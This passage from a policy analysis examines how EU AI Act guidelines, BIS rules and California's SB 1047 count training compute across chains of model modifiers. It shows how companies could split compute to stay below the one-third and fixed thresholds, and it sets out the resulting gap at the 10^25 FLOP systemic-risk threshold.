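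Many mergers combine two fine-tuned copies of the same base model. Counting the base model's compute twice would again give 1.2 × 10^25, while counting it once would give about 6 × 10^24. BIS specified that no operation counts more than once. The Commission has no such rule, though reading one into the guidelines would be sensible.

### Splitting the work

Each rule compares a threshold with what one modifier did, so several modifiers can make a large change between them without any of them crossing it. Suppose three companies work on a model in turn, and each adds 30% of the compute that the model has when it arrives:

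| Stage | Compute added, as a share of the original B | Total compute | Share of the model it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | n/a | 1.00 B | n/a |
| First modifier | 0.30 B | 1.30 B | 30% |
| Second modifier | 0.39 B | 1.69 B | 30% |
| Third modifier | 0.51 B | 2.20 B | 30% |

The finished model has used 2.2 times the compute of the original model. More than half of its training compute was used after the original developer finished, but none of the three modifiers is a provider under the one-third criterion.

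If "the original model" means the first model in the chain, the second and third modifiers exceed the one-third threshold and become providers. If it means the model that each company received, none of the modifiers does. The European Commission doesn't address chains of modifiers, but its rule that a model's cumulative compute includes the compute used to train the weights it started from suggests the second reading.

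The first reading is stricter, but three companies that each added 0.3 B would still be below the threshold. To prevent this, a regulator could count all the training since somebody last took on a provider's duties. The first company would be at 30%, and the second would be at 69% and become the provider, so the count would start again from its model. But each company would need to know B and also M for every company before it, and nobody has to publish M for a modification below the threshold.

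Companies can also stay below a fixed cutoff by dividing the added compute among themselves. Under SB 1047's cutoff of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three companies could each have added 2.9 × 10^25, for a total of 8.7 × 10^25, without any of them reaching it. The compute that can be added this way grows more slowly than under a one-third threshold, though, because the fixed allowance is the same for each modifier, while a third of the model's compute increases with each modification. Ten successive modifiers who each add just under a third can multiply the compute by almost (4/3)^10, or about 18. For a base model of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, that adds about 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, compared with at most 3 × 10^26 under the fixed cutoff.

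From August 2024, SB 1047 counted fine-tuning only if a single person did all of it. But Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) notes that the bill's definition of a "person" included a "group of persons acting in concert". Three subsidiaries that split one training run would therefore have counted as one person, while three strangers who each improved a model they had downloaded would not.

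That is a reasonable place to draw the line, because strangers can't plan around each other's compute, but it leaves unclear who is responsible for the resulting model. A covered model fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP was a derivative, as Foley's *California Dreamin'* (2024) explains, and the original developer remained responsible for it. If each round of fine-tuning counts separately, the final model is still a derivative, and the original developer is responsible for 8.7 × 10^25 FLOP of other people's training. If the rounds count together, the model is no longer a derivative, but nobody is responsible for it because no one did enough fine-tuning to count as its developer.

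EU rules partly prevent companies from splitting up training to stay under the threshold. A company that has a model developed on its behalf and puts it on the market is the provider, so it can't avoid that status by dividing the work among contractors. In a consortium, the coordinator is usually the provider. The Commission also treats all of a provider's later training as part of the same model, but it has no equivalent rule for a modifier that trains in several rounds. Unless the AI Office adds those rounds together, a company could release a new version every few months, each with 30% more compute than the last, and never become a provider.

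### The gap at the systemic-risk threshold

Splitting compute between companies matters most when the base model is just below 10^25 FLOP, because two companies are then enough to pass the threshold without either having to assess systemic risk. If a second company adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to a base model of 8 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the added compute is only 31% of the base model's.

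The gap exists only for base models trained with between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, when the modifier adds enough to pass 10^25 but less than a third of B. A modification just below a third brings the total to almost 4/3 of B, which exceeds 10^25 only if B is above 7.5 × 10^24. In the example, the second company could close the gap by adding another 2 × 10^23 FLOP, which would cost about $300,000. Its modification would then total 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP, or 34% of B, and it would become the provider of a model whose cumulative compute is above 10^25.

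Under the European Commission's counting rules, the model in the gap has used more than 10^25 FLOP, because the total includes the compute used to train the weights it started from. The AI Act therefore presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, but only a provider has to notify the Commission and assess the risks, and it isn't clear that the modified model has one. The one-third criterion is only indicative, so the Commission could still argue that the second company changed the model's systemic risk significantly and is its provider. The Commission would be making that argument after the release, to a company that had followed the published criterion.

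The April draft's test of combined compute, which the Commission later dropped, would have covered this case if the second company knew B or could reasonably be expected to know it. The July guidelines list only two events that require a provider to notify the Commission: a model reaches the compute threshold, or a modification to a model that already has high-impact capabilities exceeds the one-third criterion.

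The Commission gives no reason for the change, but two weaknesses in the test may have counted against it. The test caught companies that made only small changes to a model just below the threshold. It also excused a modifier that had no way to know B, so a developer that kept its compute secret would also have shielded everyone who modified its model. The reason can't have been that the general counting rule made the test unnecessary, because the April draft already contained that rule and the AI Office still thought the test was needed.
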